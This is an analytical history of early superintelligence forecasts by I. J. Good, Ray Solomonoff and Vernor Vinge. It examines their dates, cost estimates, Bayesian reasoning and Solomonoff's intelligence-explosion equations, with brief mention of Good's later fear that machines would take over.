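The calculation assumes that success is good. Good noted that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might make the human race redundant, but his figure of a megakeynes ignores this. If a successful machine has a probability *g* of being worth a megakeynes and otherwise does a megakeynes of harm, its average value is (2*g* − 1) megakeynes. At *g* = 0.6 this is a fifth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of success rises only to one in 200 million. At *g* = 0.5 the average value is zero, so no spending would be justified, however likely the machine was to succeed. If the possible harm were ten times the possible benefit, *g* would have to be above 91 per cent. The decision therefore depends far more on whether people can control the machine than on its price or the chance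 of building it.

Even if the value is positive, the calculation is only a reason to try. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of success can be an excellent bet, so a value in megakeynes doesn't establish that success within the century is more likely than not. The calculation could have affected the date by persuading people to pay for the work, but Good didn't expect it to persuade them very far. Much of the benefit would go to people who had paid nothing, just as Keynes himself received very little of the £100,000 million.

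By Good's figures, £100 million ($280 million at the exchange rate of the time) would buy 28 million artificial neurons at $10 each, about 0.3 per cent of a brain. For that sum to cover a whole brain, the price of a neuron would have to fall from $10 to under three cents, a factor of nearly 360. If the price halved every two years from 1964, it would reach that level in 1981; if it halved every four years, it would do so in 1998. The slower rate gives something like Good's deadline, at least for hardware parity, but he didn't give a rate, so we can't tell whether he reasoned this way.

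Good did expect the budget to grow. He predicted that by about 1980 the feats of people and machines working in very close partnership would probably encourage large grants for further development. He thought these partnerships, a form of intelligence amplification, would probably produce the best intellectual work until people built an ultraintelligent machine. The machine would contribute speed and accuracy, and the person imagination. The mathematician Max Newman had told him in 1946 that mathematicians might use an electronic computer as "rough paper", and Good thought a chess player could already do so quite effectively. He also expected machines to take over part of the imaginative work, because much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master.

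This is the closest the paper comes to a timetable. It also eases a problem raised by Good's 1958 argument that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it approached a critical size. If partnerships between people and computers did valuable work at every stage, funders would not have to pay for everything before seeing useful results. But better results from partnerships might equally have led funders to pay for more partnerships, which were cheaper and already worked, rather than a mechanical brain.

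### Bowden's objection and the price of a better brain

In August 1962 the physicist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good had heard another speaker make a similar point, and took this as a sign that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion.'" He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that if people could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost.

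This answer to Bowden is stronger than it needs to be. If the step from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence multiplied the cost by a hundred instead of two, the machine would cost $10 trillion at $10 a neuron. Nobody could have raised that much in 1965, but it is still a tiny fraction of a megakeynes. Bowden's objection applies only to a project that stops at human level, because human reproduction can't produce anyone who far surpasses every human being.

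The cost multiple affects the date much more. If the price of components halves every four years, a machine that costs twice as much becomes affordable four years later, and one that costs a hundred times as much becomes affordable nearly twenty-seven years later. With the larger multiple, if an ordinary machine were affordable in 1990, a sufficiently improved one would not be affordable until about 2017, well after the end of the century.

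Good didn't say what the extra money would buy, but he seems to have had in mind a network twice as large. A second machine would only add another ordinary mind, which wouldn't produce one that far surpasses Newton, and doubling the speed would only produce ordinary conclusions in half the time. In his 1962 essay, he had written that a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more than an ordinary baby, and he presumably meant this larger increase to make the machine more intelligent than any human.

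In a parenthesis in his paper, Good mentioned a report that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If doubling the number of neurons were enough for ultraintelligence, whales should have it. They are a poor test, because without hands or writing they might have little opportunity to show a powerful intellect. Still, the largest brains that anyone could examine gave Good's claim no clear support.

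A different part of the paper gives a better argument for a small multiple. Good thought that a baby's early ability to make sense of the world is more remarkable than any later intellectual development, even though it goes only a little beyond what other animals achieve. If so, "most of the struggle" in making an ultraintelligent machine would be to make one with the intelligence of an ape, and the remaining distance, through ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence, would be comparatively short. He offered this as an opinion, and it concerns human ability only up to the highest level that people have reached, so it doesn't show how hard it is to go much further.

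Good could have given Bowden other answers that need no assumption about doubling. Children take some twenty years to educate, and each one has to start from the beginning. If engineers could copy a trained network, they would need to train it only once. Good also pointed out that a machine could keep a complete record of its experiences, on film for example, and so have perfect recall. It might also run much faster than a brain. Doubling the speed would not make it ultraintelligent, but a machine that did a year's ordinary thinking in a minute would change science even if a competent person could have had all of its ideas. On that view, a machine of ordinary human intelligence might be economical, and Bowden and Good were both wrong to think otherwise.

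Economists would describe the disagreement as one about returns, meaning how much more intelligence each extra unit of spending or intelligence produces. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paragraph on the explosion and still describes the growth rate from reinvesting intelligence as an open problem. When Good wrote "fairly probable", he was guessing at the same quantity, and no one had yet built a machine on which to measure it.

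### What a Bayesian meant by "more probable than not"

Good regarded probabilities as only partially ordered, which means that a person can't always say which of two events is more likely. He also held that an estimate of a probability should nearly always be a range. In these terms, "more probable than not" compares the machine's arriving by the deadline with its not arriving. Good could make that comparison without an exact figure, but only if his whole range lay above one half. A range of 40 to 70 per cent would not have justified the phrase.

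His theory also specified how he should have reached such a belief. A reasoner starts with initial odds and multiplies them by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. The factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Good preferred to add the logarithms of these factors, which he called weights of evidence. Someone who initially gave the machine a one in ten chance of arriving by 2000, or odds of 1 to 9, would need evidence with a combined factor of more than nine to find it more probable than not. Good did not apply this method to his own forecast, and gave neither initial odds nor weights.

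As a Bayesian, Good should also have expected to revise his forecast in light of evidence. Gizmodo recounts that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence could have moved him from zero. Years without a machine would count against his forecast, but some would count more than others. Suppose he gave the machine a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 1980, a 50 per cent chance of arriving between then and the end of the century, and a 45 per cent chance of arriving later or never. If none had appeared by 1980, he should still have put the chance of one by the end of the century at about 53 per cent (50 ÷ 95). If there was still none by about 1990, with half of the 50 per cent now ruled out, the chance should have fallen to 36 per cent (25 ÷ 70). Since Good expected large grants only from about 1980, he could consistently have kept believing his forecast through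 fifteen years without a machine.

The 1965 forecast is looser than Good's earlier guess of 1978 because it allows twenty-two more years and names no most likely year. But it is also stricter, because the earlier guess applied only if machine intelligence had no ceiling, which Good thought merely "odds on", and the 1965 forecast has no such condition.

The two forecasts could therefore almost express the same beliefs. The illustrative figures given above for Good's 1958 lecture imply a 50 per cent chance of a useful artificial brain by the end of 1988, and just under 52 per cent by the end of 2000 if the later chances were spread evenly. Someone with those beliefs could give a year in the late 1970s as a best guess assuming success, and the end of the century as a date by which success was more probable than not.

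Other details suggest that he had really become more cautious. In 1962 he thought the main problem was to match a small lizard, but by 1965 it was to match an ape, which leaves much more to do before the easy part begins. His central estimate for the cost of a brain in 1962 came to five cents per neuron. In 1965 he allowed $10, two hundred times as much, although the earlier figure may have assumed that one fast component could do the work of many neurons.

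The clearest sign is that Good now expected people to still be seeking large grants to develop the machine in 1980, two years after his earlier guess for the explosion itself. In 1958 he had allowed twenty years to develop a useful artificial brain. Adding twenty years to 1980 gives the end of the century, but Good never did this sum, and its agreement with his estimate may be a coincidence.

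## From Good's revised date to Vinge's first warnings, 1970 to 1986

Five years after he set his end-of-century deadline, Good (1970) reviewed the history of computing and used it to predict the future in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. Muehlhauser quotes his new date for the ultraintelligent machine as "c. 1994 ± 10", a range of 1984 to 2004 with a central wait of twenty-four years. Good now added and subtracted ten years, whereas in 1959 he had multiplied and divided the wait by one and a half. The older method would have given a similar range, 1986 to 2006.

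The new date also fits the 1965 forecast. Suppose Good meant his range to cover about two-thirds of the probability in a bell curve centred on 1994. Then the machine, if it was ever built, had a little under a three-in-four chance of arriving by the end of 2000. Someone who believed this and was at least 70 per cent sure that it would eventually be built could still call its arrival within the century "more probable than not".

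### Thirteen generations of computers

Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, eight of which had already arrived. The historian Paul Ceruzzi, in a message to which Randell (2022) replied, recalled that the series led to a computer that would spontaneously say "Cogito ergo sum" and, shortly afterwards, "I am that I am", God's words in the Book of Exodus. If the ultraintelligent machine belonged at the end of the series, the remaining five generations had to arrive in about twenty-four years, or about one every five years.

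A generation is a poor unit for measuring time, because whoever draws up the list decides where each one ends. The list also shifts from describing a machine's parts to describing what it can do. Good's entry for a British codebreaking machine of 1943, the then-secret Colossus, which he did not name, lists about 1,000 gas-filled tubes, punched paper tape for input and a typewriter for output. Randell (1972) reprinted the entry in *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers*. An engineer can extend a series of such entries by predicting faster and smaller parts, but can't use trends in parts to predict when a computer will announce its own existence, because that is a new ability.

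Even the hardware figures were uncertain. Good said the wartime machine ran at 100,000 pulses per second, but Donald Michie, who had also worked on it, told Randell that the fastest version managed only 5,000. In 1965 Good had expected a billion pulses per second by 1980. Speed would have to double every 2.8 years to reach a billion from Good's figure for 1943, or every 2.1 years from Michie's. Good probably didn't base his forecast on this machine alone.

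Good also proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped they would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, four years before the early end of his range. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not founded until 2000, six years after his central date.

Good later became much gloomier about the danger. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good, in a 1998 biographical note, recalled having written that human survival depended on building the machine early, and now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

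### Good's four dates compared

| Published | Date | Wait from publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 years |

The 1965 entry, which shows the longest wait, is a deadline by which Good thought success more likely than not, while the other three are his best guesses. Among those three, the wait shrank by four years between 1959 and 1962, then grew by eight between 1962 and 1970, leaving it four years longer than in 1959. Over those last eight years, his predicted date moved two years later for every year that passed.

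The absence of a machine by 1972 can't explain a shift that large, because Good hadn't expected one yet. On the illustrative figures given earlier for his 1958 lecture, the chance of success before 1972 was only 10 per cent. Someone who held those beliefs and had seen no useful artificial brain by 1972 should have moved the central date, assuming eventual success, from 1979 to about 1981. A move to 1994 requires other bad news or a change of mind about how hard the problem is.

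AI research suffered setbacks in the late 1960s. An American advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, the US government then cancelled its funding for the work. Good had argued in 1962 that people would be able to programme computers in ordinary language if and only if nearly perfect translation was possible. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural network research, Good's preferred route, soon dwindled.

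These setbacks may not have changed Good's date much. He had already dropped the 1978 date by the time of his 1965 paper, so most of the delay probably predates both setbacks. If so, he kept roughly the same timetable through five discouraging years.

Many specialists expected a longer wait than Good did. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years and 42 per cent later. Good's central date of 1994 was twenty-two years after the survey, near the start of the middle range, although he was forecasting a machine far above the adult human level.

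### Solomonoff's milestones

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked on the mathematics of how machines can learn general rules from data. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the forecast into seven milestones, A to G. He dated most of the later ones by intervals, and the dates below come from adding these up, counting "a few years" as three.

| Milestone | Solomonoff's estimate | Dates this implies |
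|---|---|---|
| A. The Dartmouth summer study group, which began modern AI research | Already past | 1956 |
| B. A general theory of problem solving | Probably 2 to 25 years away | 1987 to 2010 |
| C. A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 or 10 years after B | 1992 to 2020 |
| D. A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 or 10 years after B | 1992 to 2020 |
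| E. Near-human problem solving in the fields for which people designed the machine | A few years after C and D | 1995 to 2023 |
| F. Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2005 to 2033 |
| G. Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after F | 2016 to 2044 |

These dates are on the early side, since Solomonoff said that C and D might take "as little as" five or ten years. He thought that B could take from one to fifty years, and fifty would delay G until 2069.

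Nearly all the uncertainty was therefore about when somebody would find the theory. Solomonoff called finding the theory the most critical bottleneck and thought too few people were working on it. Expert systems, programs that apply a large store of facts about one field, had become profitable and were drawing bright graduate students into industry. Good had hoped in 1965 that a vast amount of hardware could make up for a careless design. Solomonoff agreed that a machine needed at least the brain's computing capacity, but he didn't expect hardware to make up for the lack of a theory.

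He doubted one possible shortcut, the Japanese plan to put a large number of expert systems into one very fast computer. Expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, so if unconscious thought works in a significantly different way, as many people suspected, adding more expert systems would leave out much of what makes human thinking interesting.

The evidence for milestone C was also poor in 1985. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields, but Lenat had not gotten it to find good rules of thumb for its own operation. He remained optimistic and was still working on the problem.

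Solomonoff and Good both described a runaway increase in machine intelligence, but Solomonoff's transition is much slower than the very short one Good had expected in 1959. Solomonoff estimated that about twenty-one years would pass between a machine with roughly human ability and one that far exceeds the entire research community.

### Infinitely many doublings in a finite time

Solomonoff's most surprising result is that once machines do the research that improves machines, their capacity could in theory become infinite by a definite date. The halving pattern described earlier for Good's argument shows how. If the first doubling of capability takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total time is

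*S* = 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives

*S*/2 = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

The second series is the same as the first without the 4. Subtracting it from the first leaves *S*/2 = 4, so *S* = 8. All the doublings in the series therefore take place within eight years.

| Doublings completed | Capability | Length of the latest doubling | Time left before year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 years | 4 years |
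| 2 | 4 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 8 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 days | 3 days |
| 20 | About 1 million | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |

Progress looks unremarkable for most of the eight years. After six years the machines are only four times as capable as at the start, a level they would have reached in eight years at the original rate. Someone who fitted an exponential curve to the first two doublings would badly misjudge the next two years.

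If the first doubling takes *d* years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of *d*/(1 − *r*) years, provided that *r* is less than 1. With *d* = 4 and *r* = 0.9, the total is forty years. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes four years, which is ordinary exponential growth, and the total has no limit.

A forecast that each generation of machines will arrive faster than the one before doesn't by itself imply a date by which capability becomes infinite. Suppose successive doublings take 4 years, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on. The times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so capability remains finite at every date. Even so, a thousand doublings would take only about thirty years, and that much growth is far beyond anything a physical machine could achieve.

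### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff derived the shrinking times from an assumption about research. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community alone counting as 1. He let *x* stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. The letter *R* stands for yearly spending on machine researchers, in units such that *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. There are two equations:

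d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*

Under the first, the community grows each year by the computing power that the year's money buys. Under the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff thought the human community halved the price of computing about every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. When there are as many machine researchers as human ones, *c* is 2 and the price halves every two years.

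The second equation is the same as d*x*/d*t* = *A* *c* *x*. Dividing it by the first removes time:

d*x*/d*c* = *A* *c*/*R*

Since *x* = 1 when *c* = 1, this gives *R* *x* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2, and therefore

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

The infinity comes from the squared term. When *c* is large, the other terms hardly matter, and a community twice as large grows four times as fast. Its next doubling requires twice as much growth, so it takes half as long. This is the same halving series as before, but Solomonoff derived it from the behaviour of researchers and prices.

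To put a date on the result, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers advance computer science, and used 10,000 machines to match them, which would have cost $100 billion. If the price halves every four years, it falls by a factor of about 1,000 in forty years, so the same machines would cost $100 million in 2025. He started the equations from there, with spending of $10 million a year, or *R* = 0.1.

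| Size of the community | Years after 2025 | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (people only) | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks |
| Infinite | 11.0 | None |

Solomonoff printed 11.11 years for the last row, slightly more than the exact solution, which gives 2036. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and that "infinity is a bit high". But he thought a growth factor of at least 100 was very likely within the eleven years, and counted that as milestone G.

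Spending affects the date surprisingly little. The infinity comes after 4.5 years if *R* is 1 ($100 million a year) and after 21.4 years if *R* is 0.01 ($1 million a year). Even $10,000 a year would produce it in about 47 years, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper and a tiny budget eventually buys a large machine community. This is a reason to distrust the equations, since they imply that a hobbyist could bring about an intelligence explosion within a working lifetime.

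After he finished the paper, Solomonoff added two corrections. His price for a brain might have been too low by a factor of three to ten, which at his rate of improvement would delay the start by six to thirteen years. But he thought he had also overestimated, by at least as much, the machine capacity needed to match the human community. Scientists can share their ideas only through speech and writing, which are slow, whereas the parts of one large machine can share everything quickly and in detail. A machine with ten times the capacity might therefore do much more than ten times the research. He expected the two corrections to partly cancel, so he did not change his dates.

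### Assumptions and limits

The 2036 date assumes that milestone E, a programme that does computer science as well as a person, is reached by 2025, because without one $100 million of hardware adds nothing to *c*. His milestones imply that E would probably arrive by 2023, so the two parts of the paper are just about consistent, but a late theory would delay everything after it.

The equations also assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep halving the price of computing every four years forever, but research might get harder as the easier ideas run out. If progress starts at the same rate but each halving takes twice as much research as the one before, the square disappears from the growth equation and the community grows exponentially, eventually doubling about every five years. After eleven years, when Solomonoff's equations make the community infinite, it would be less than four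 times its original size, and it would take thirty-six years to grow a hundredfold. Of his assumptions about growth, the constant halving time probably matters most to the date, and he supported it only with the past record of computing.

Factories impose another limit. For the community to grow a hundredfold on his schedule, the price of computing would have to be halving every two weeks by the end. Engineers can't design a chip, equip a plant to make it and install the products in two weeks, however clever they are. If the price halves at most once a year, the community still grows a hundredfold, but it takes nearly fourteen years instead of eleven, and the community never becomes infinite.

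Computing may also have a lowest possible price. By the time the community has grown a hundredfold, a dollar buys nearly nine million times as much computing as it did in 1985. Solomonoff saw several new technologies that could sustain progress for "several more orders of magnitude", but admitted that his confidence in progress beyond them was only faith based on past performance. If computing per dollar stopped improving after rising another 1,000-fold from its 2025 level, his budget would then add machines at a constant rate, equivalent to a hundred human communities a year. The hundredfold increase would come only a few months late.

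Running costs could restrict growth more. The equations include the price of hardware but not of electricity, buildings or repairs. If running each machine always cost $1,000 a year, an annual budget of $10 million would run only 10,000 machines, even if the hardware was free. The machine community would stop growing once it equalled the human one, unless its work earned enough to pay for more machines.

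These limits all remove the infinity, but they delay the dates by very different amounts. Slow factories push Solomonoff's dates back by about three years, and diminishing returns to research by twenty-five. The fact that nothing physical can become infinite doesn't rule out a hundredfold increase within a decade or two.

Solomonoff illustrated such an increase with the previous century, which had produced relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, space travel and computers. A community a hundred times as large, he suggested, might produce as much in a single year. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology to people, and thought it would be foolish to use any that people could not understand. Machines might also predict the social effects, although he noted that publishing a prediction can make it false by changing what people do.

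### Vinge before 1993

Vinge was less hopeful that people would be able to follow. He wrote in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni* that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own". He predicted that human history would then have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and that the world would pass far beyond human understanding. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its *Singularity* entry. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling" at the subject.

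The passage gives no year. Vinge says only "soon", which could mean 1995 or 2040 for an event on this scale, so nobody can score his claim as they can score Good's. He gave an indirect clue when he complained that the singularity made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible, and that to set a story more than a century ahead a writer needed "a nuclear war in between". He seems to have expected that, without such a disaster, the world would become unintelligible by about 2083. This limit is very loose, more than fifty years after the end of the window he gave in 1993, and he raised it as a problem for novelists.

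Good's 1965 deadline was unconditional, so a nuclear war that stopped all research would have counted against it. Vinge's remark allows for disaster, which implies that a war could postpone the singularity for generations without showing that he had misjudged the technology.

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes. He recalled thinking that if people ever achieved human-equivalent intelligence, "very soon things would be very different". Here "soon" describes how quickly the world would change once such intelligence arrived, whereas in the column it describes the arrival itself. The column therefore made the bolder claim, though it gave no date.

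Vinge had explored some of the same ideas in fiction. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose mind is linked to a computer, and Vinge (2005) lists it as an example of intelligence amplification. In "True Names" (1981), a computer program grows far beyond its original purpose, and two people briefly gain superhuman abilities by taking over much of the world's computing power. These stories cover two of the routes he later included in his forecast, an artificial mind and an enhanced human one. They are about what greater intelligence might be like and don't predict when it will come.

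*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) gives a more definite date. Its characters have skipped millions of years in stasis and find that the rest of humanity disappeared in the twenty-third century, possibly through a singularity. The late date follows from the invented history of the preceding novel, *The Peace War* (1984), in which war, plagues and a government that bans advanced technology hold progress back for decades. Vinge's column had said that a writer would need this kind of catastrophe. The date would contradict the column's "soon" and the window of 2005 to 2030 only if it were a forecast.

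## Vinge's 1993 forecast: between 2005 and 2030

Ten years after he wrote only "soon" in *Omni*, Vinge gave a date range for the Singularity at a two-day symposium in Westlake, Ohio, at the end of March 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the event. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers hoped to encourage thinking across disciplines about the technology that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. The four keynote speakers, each well known in two fields, included Vinge and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) was Vinge's source for the trend in computer hardware.

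### Four routes to one event

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce an entity of greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up".
- Interfaces join people and computers so closely that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

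Vinge thought that having four routes was a further reason for confidence, because the event fails to happen only if all of them fail. If each route has a 40 per cent chance of success by 2030, and the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.6^4, or 13 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. Having several routes also makes the expected date earlier, because only the first success matters. If a single route is equally likely to succeed at any time between 2005 and 2045, its average date is 2025. With four such routes, the average date of the first success is 2013.

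These figures are too favourable, since Vinge himself said that the first three routes depend largely on better hardware. Suppose instead that hardware has a 60 per cent chance of becoming good enough by 2030, and that each of the three routes then has a two-in-three chance. Each still has a 40 per cent chance overall, but they now tend to fail together:

P(at least one of the three) = 0.6 × (1 − (1/3)^3) = 0.58

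P(at least one of the three, or biology) = 1 − 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.75

Vinge later pointed out in a note to *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of the essay, that the biological route may not be independent either. If it needs the same hardware as the others, the total probability can't exceed 60 per cent, however many routes there are. Having several routes therefore protects the forecast much better against the failure of one line of research than against a halt in hardware progress.

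Vinge didn't say how to recognise success by the third route. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, yet he would have been surprised if the event came before 2005, so such scores apparently weren't enough. The best clue is his definition of the Singularity, which requires the new intelligence to drive progress. Even with that definition, two judges in 2030 could agree about everything people and computers had done together and still disagree about whether the combination was superhuman.

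Vinge also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which is better in some deeper way. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. His forecast doesn't specify which degree of superhumanity must arrive by 2030. The weak form would come almost automatically once people had the software for a human-equivalent mind. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a programme that thinks at human speed now will think ten times as fast in five years. This helps explain why Vinge expected human-level machines to lead quickly to better ones, which he called "only a small leap to imagine" in a 1995 *Wired* interview collected by Elon University.

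### Why amplification looked easier than AI

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in developing the human mind, so he reasoned that adding to it should be easier than finding out what it is and then building a machine that reproduces all of it. He cited two ideas from biology as a precedent, which he called conjectural. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive, crystalline kind, and Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a great driving force in evolution.

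Many of the projects Vinge proposed were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he wanted programmes that let human intuition steer a mathematical search. He thought work on the Internet was moving fastest and might produce the Singularity "before anything else". To illustrate the Internet's power, he guessed that the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity if the people who ran them couldn't get help from one another on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups.

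Direct connections to the brain were further off. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims, and that a link through the optic nerve might carry a million. But the faster link would require a detailed map of the visual system and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new pathway to those already in the brain would be harder still, so he suggested installing the connections while an embryo's brain was forming, beginning with animals. This could hardly have met his 2030 deadline in people, because anyone turning twenty by then with such a connection would have needed it before birth, in about 2010.

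Amplifying human intelligence has the advantage of starting from a working mind, but that advantage may not last. Engineers can redesign every part of a computer, whereas a person's neurons stay slow and are hard to reach. As the computer improves, the person may begin to slow the team down, and progress would then be fastest without them. AI could therefore reach superhuman intelligence sooner, even if amplification is easier to begin.

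With amplification, the computer also doesn't have to match a human brain, because the person supplies one. Vinge didn't mention this advantage. It means that a person and computer together could become superhuman years before hardware matches the brain, which makes the early part of his window easier to defend than it would be for AI alone.

### From the hardware trend to a date

Vinge justified his date in two sentences. He wrote that hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades, and "based largely on this trend" he believed that the event would occur during the next thirty years. *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), later that year. That version omits the word "largely", which leaves the trend as the only stated basis.

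He gave no rate of improvement and no figure for the brain, but other passages in the paper supply most of the missing reasoning:

1. Computers become more powerful at a steady rate.
2. It is probably foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine until hardware is as powerful as a human brain.
3. Even then, the software will be tricky and will take many false starts and experiments.
4. So machines will wake up only after their hardware has become substantially more powerful than a brain.

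Vinge allowed one exception to the second step, though he considered the exception far-fetched. People could run a human-equivalent mind on weaker hardware if they accepted that it would be slow. On hardware with a thousandth of the brain's power, the mind would take nearly three years to do a day's thinking.

He didn't explain why experiments would need more power than a brain has. One likely reason is that each experiment would otherwise take too long. On a computer that only equals the brain, researchers would need twenty years to give an artificial mind twenty years of experience, and might then find that they had designed it badly. To run the same test in a month, they would need 240 times the brain's power. If power doubles every 18 months, they would have that about twelve years after hardware parity.

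Vinge expanded on the software problem during the symposium's panel discussion, which NASA printed. Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that "design" was perhaps too strong a word. He said programmers were starting to let their existing tools generate possible solutions, then keep whatever worked well and do more of it. He added that they might end up with a creature they didn't understand, as parents do.

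If he was right, faster computers would also help solve the software problem by allowing more trials. Moravec told the panel that this had already happened in his own field. In the 1970s, researchers wrote their computer vision programmes by hand, and these never really worked. With about a hundred times as much computing power, the best programmes now adjusted several thousand settings for themselves. Moravec (1998) later claimed more generally that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. Vinge's date depends on something like this being true, because the hardware curve shows only when people could run the software, not when they will have it.

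Vinge took his hardware curve from Moravec, whose timetable was considerably slower. In his symposium paper, Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn by 2020, robots that rehearse their actions in simulation by 2030, and robots that also reason by 2040. He described machines replacing people in every essential task only under the heading "2050+", at least twenty years after the end of Vinge's range. He expected programmes that only reason to be "quite superhuman" in about forty years, but thought that seeing and moving were much harder to reproduce because they had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Vinge's event doesn't require a robot that can do everything, so the two forecasts are compatible.

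### The 1992 workshop on machines that think

In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". According to Ars Electronica (1993), Danny Hillis had helped found the company in 1983 to build the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with a structure closer to that of a brain. The participants, as Vinge remarked, were unsurprisingly not very sympathetic to arguments against machine intelligence. They generally agreed that a mind doesn't have to be biological and that algorithms are central to having one. They disagreed about how much raw computing power a brain has:

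- A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, or a factor of 1,000.
- The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short, a factor of ten billion.

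The last group relied on work such as a 1991 model by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, in which the internal skeleton of each neuron also processes information. Vinge didn't say how many people attended, so the size of the majority is unknown. People who accept an invitation to discuss how they will build a thinking machine are also likely to be more hopeful than other experts.

We can turn the two minority views into dates if we assume that computing power doubles every 18 months. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, or almost exactly five years, so a gap of *n* orders of magnitude closes in about 5*n* years. The 18-month figure is only an example, and at the symposium Moravec gave a slower rate, a thousandfold increase every twenty years.

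| Gap in 1992 | Doublings needed | Parity with a doubling every 18 months | Parity at Moravec's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three orders of magnitude | 10 | 15 years, in 2007 | 20 years, in 2012 |
| Ten orders of magnitude | 33 | 50 years, in 2042 | 67 years, in 2059 |

The disagreement about neurons changes the date of parity by at least thirty-five years, while the choice of growth rate changes it by five years in the first row and seventeen in the second.

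Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina. He compared its circuits with computer vision programmes and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the same work. Scaling that up to the whole brain gave ten trillion calculations per second, equal to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He said the average computer of 1993 was a million times less capable than a person in perception and movement. At the rate of improvement he used, closing that gap would take forty years.

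The range of ten to forty years may thus reflect the price of the computer as much as uncertainty about the brain. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have as much by 2030. One supercomputer would be enough to run the first superhuman mind, but if thousands of researchers each need a machine that powerful for their failed attempts, the date of the $1,000 computer matters more.

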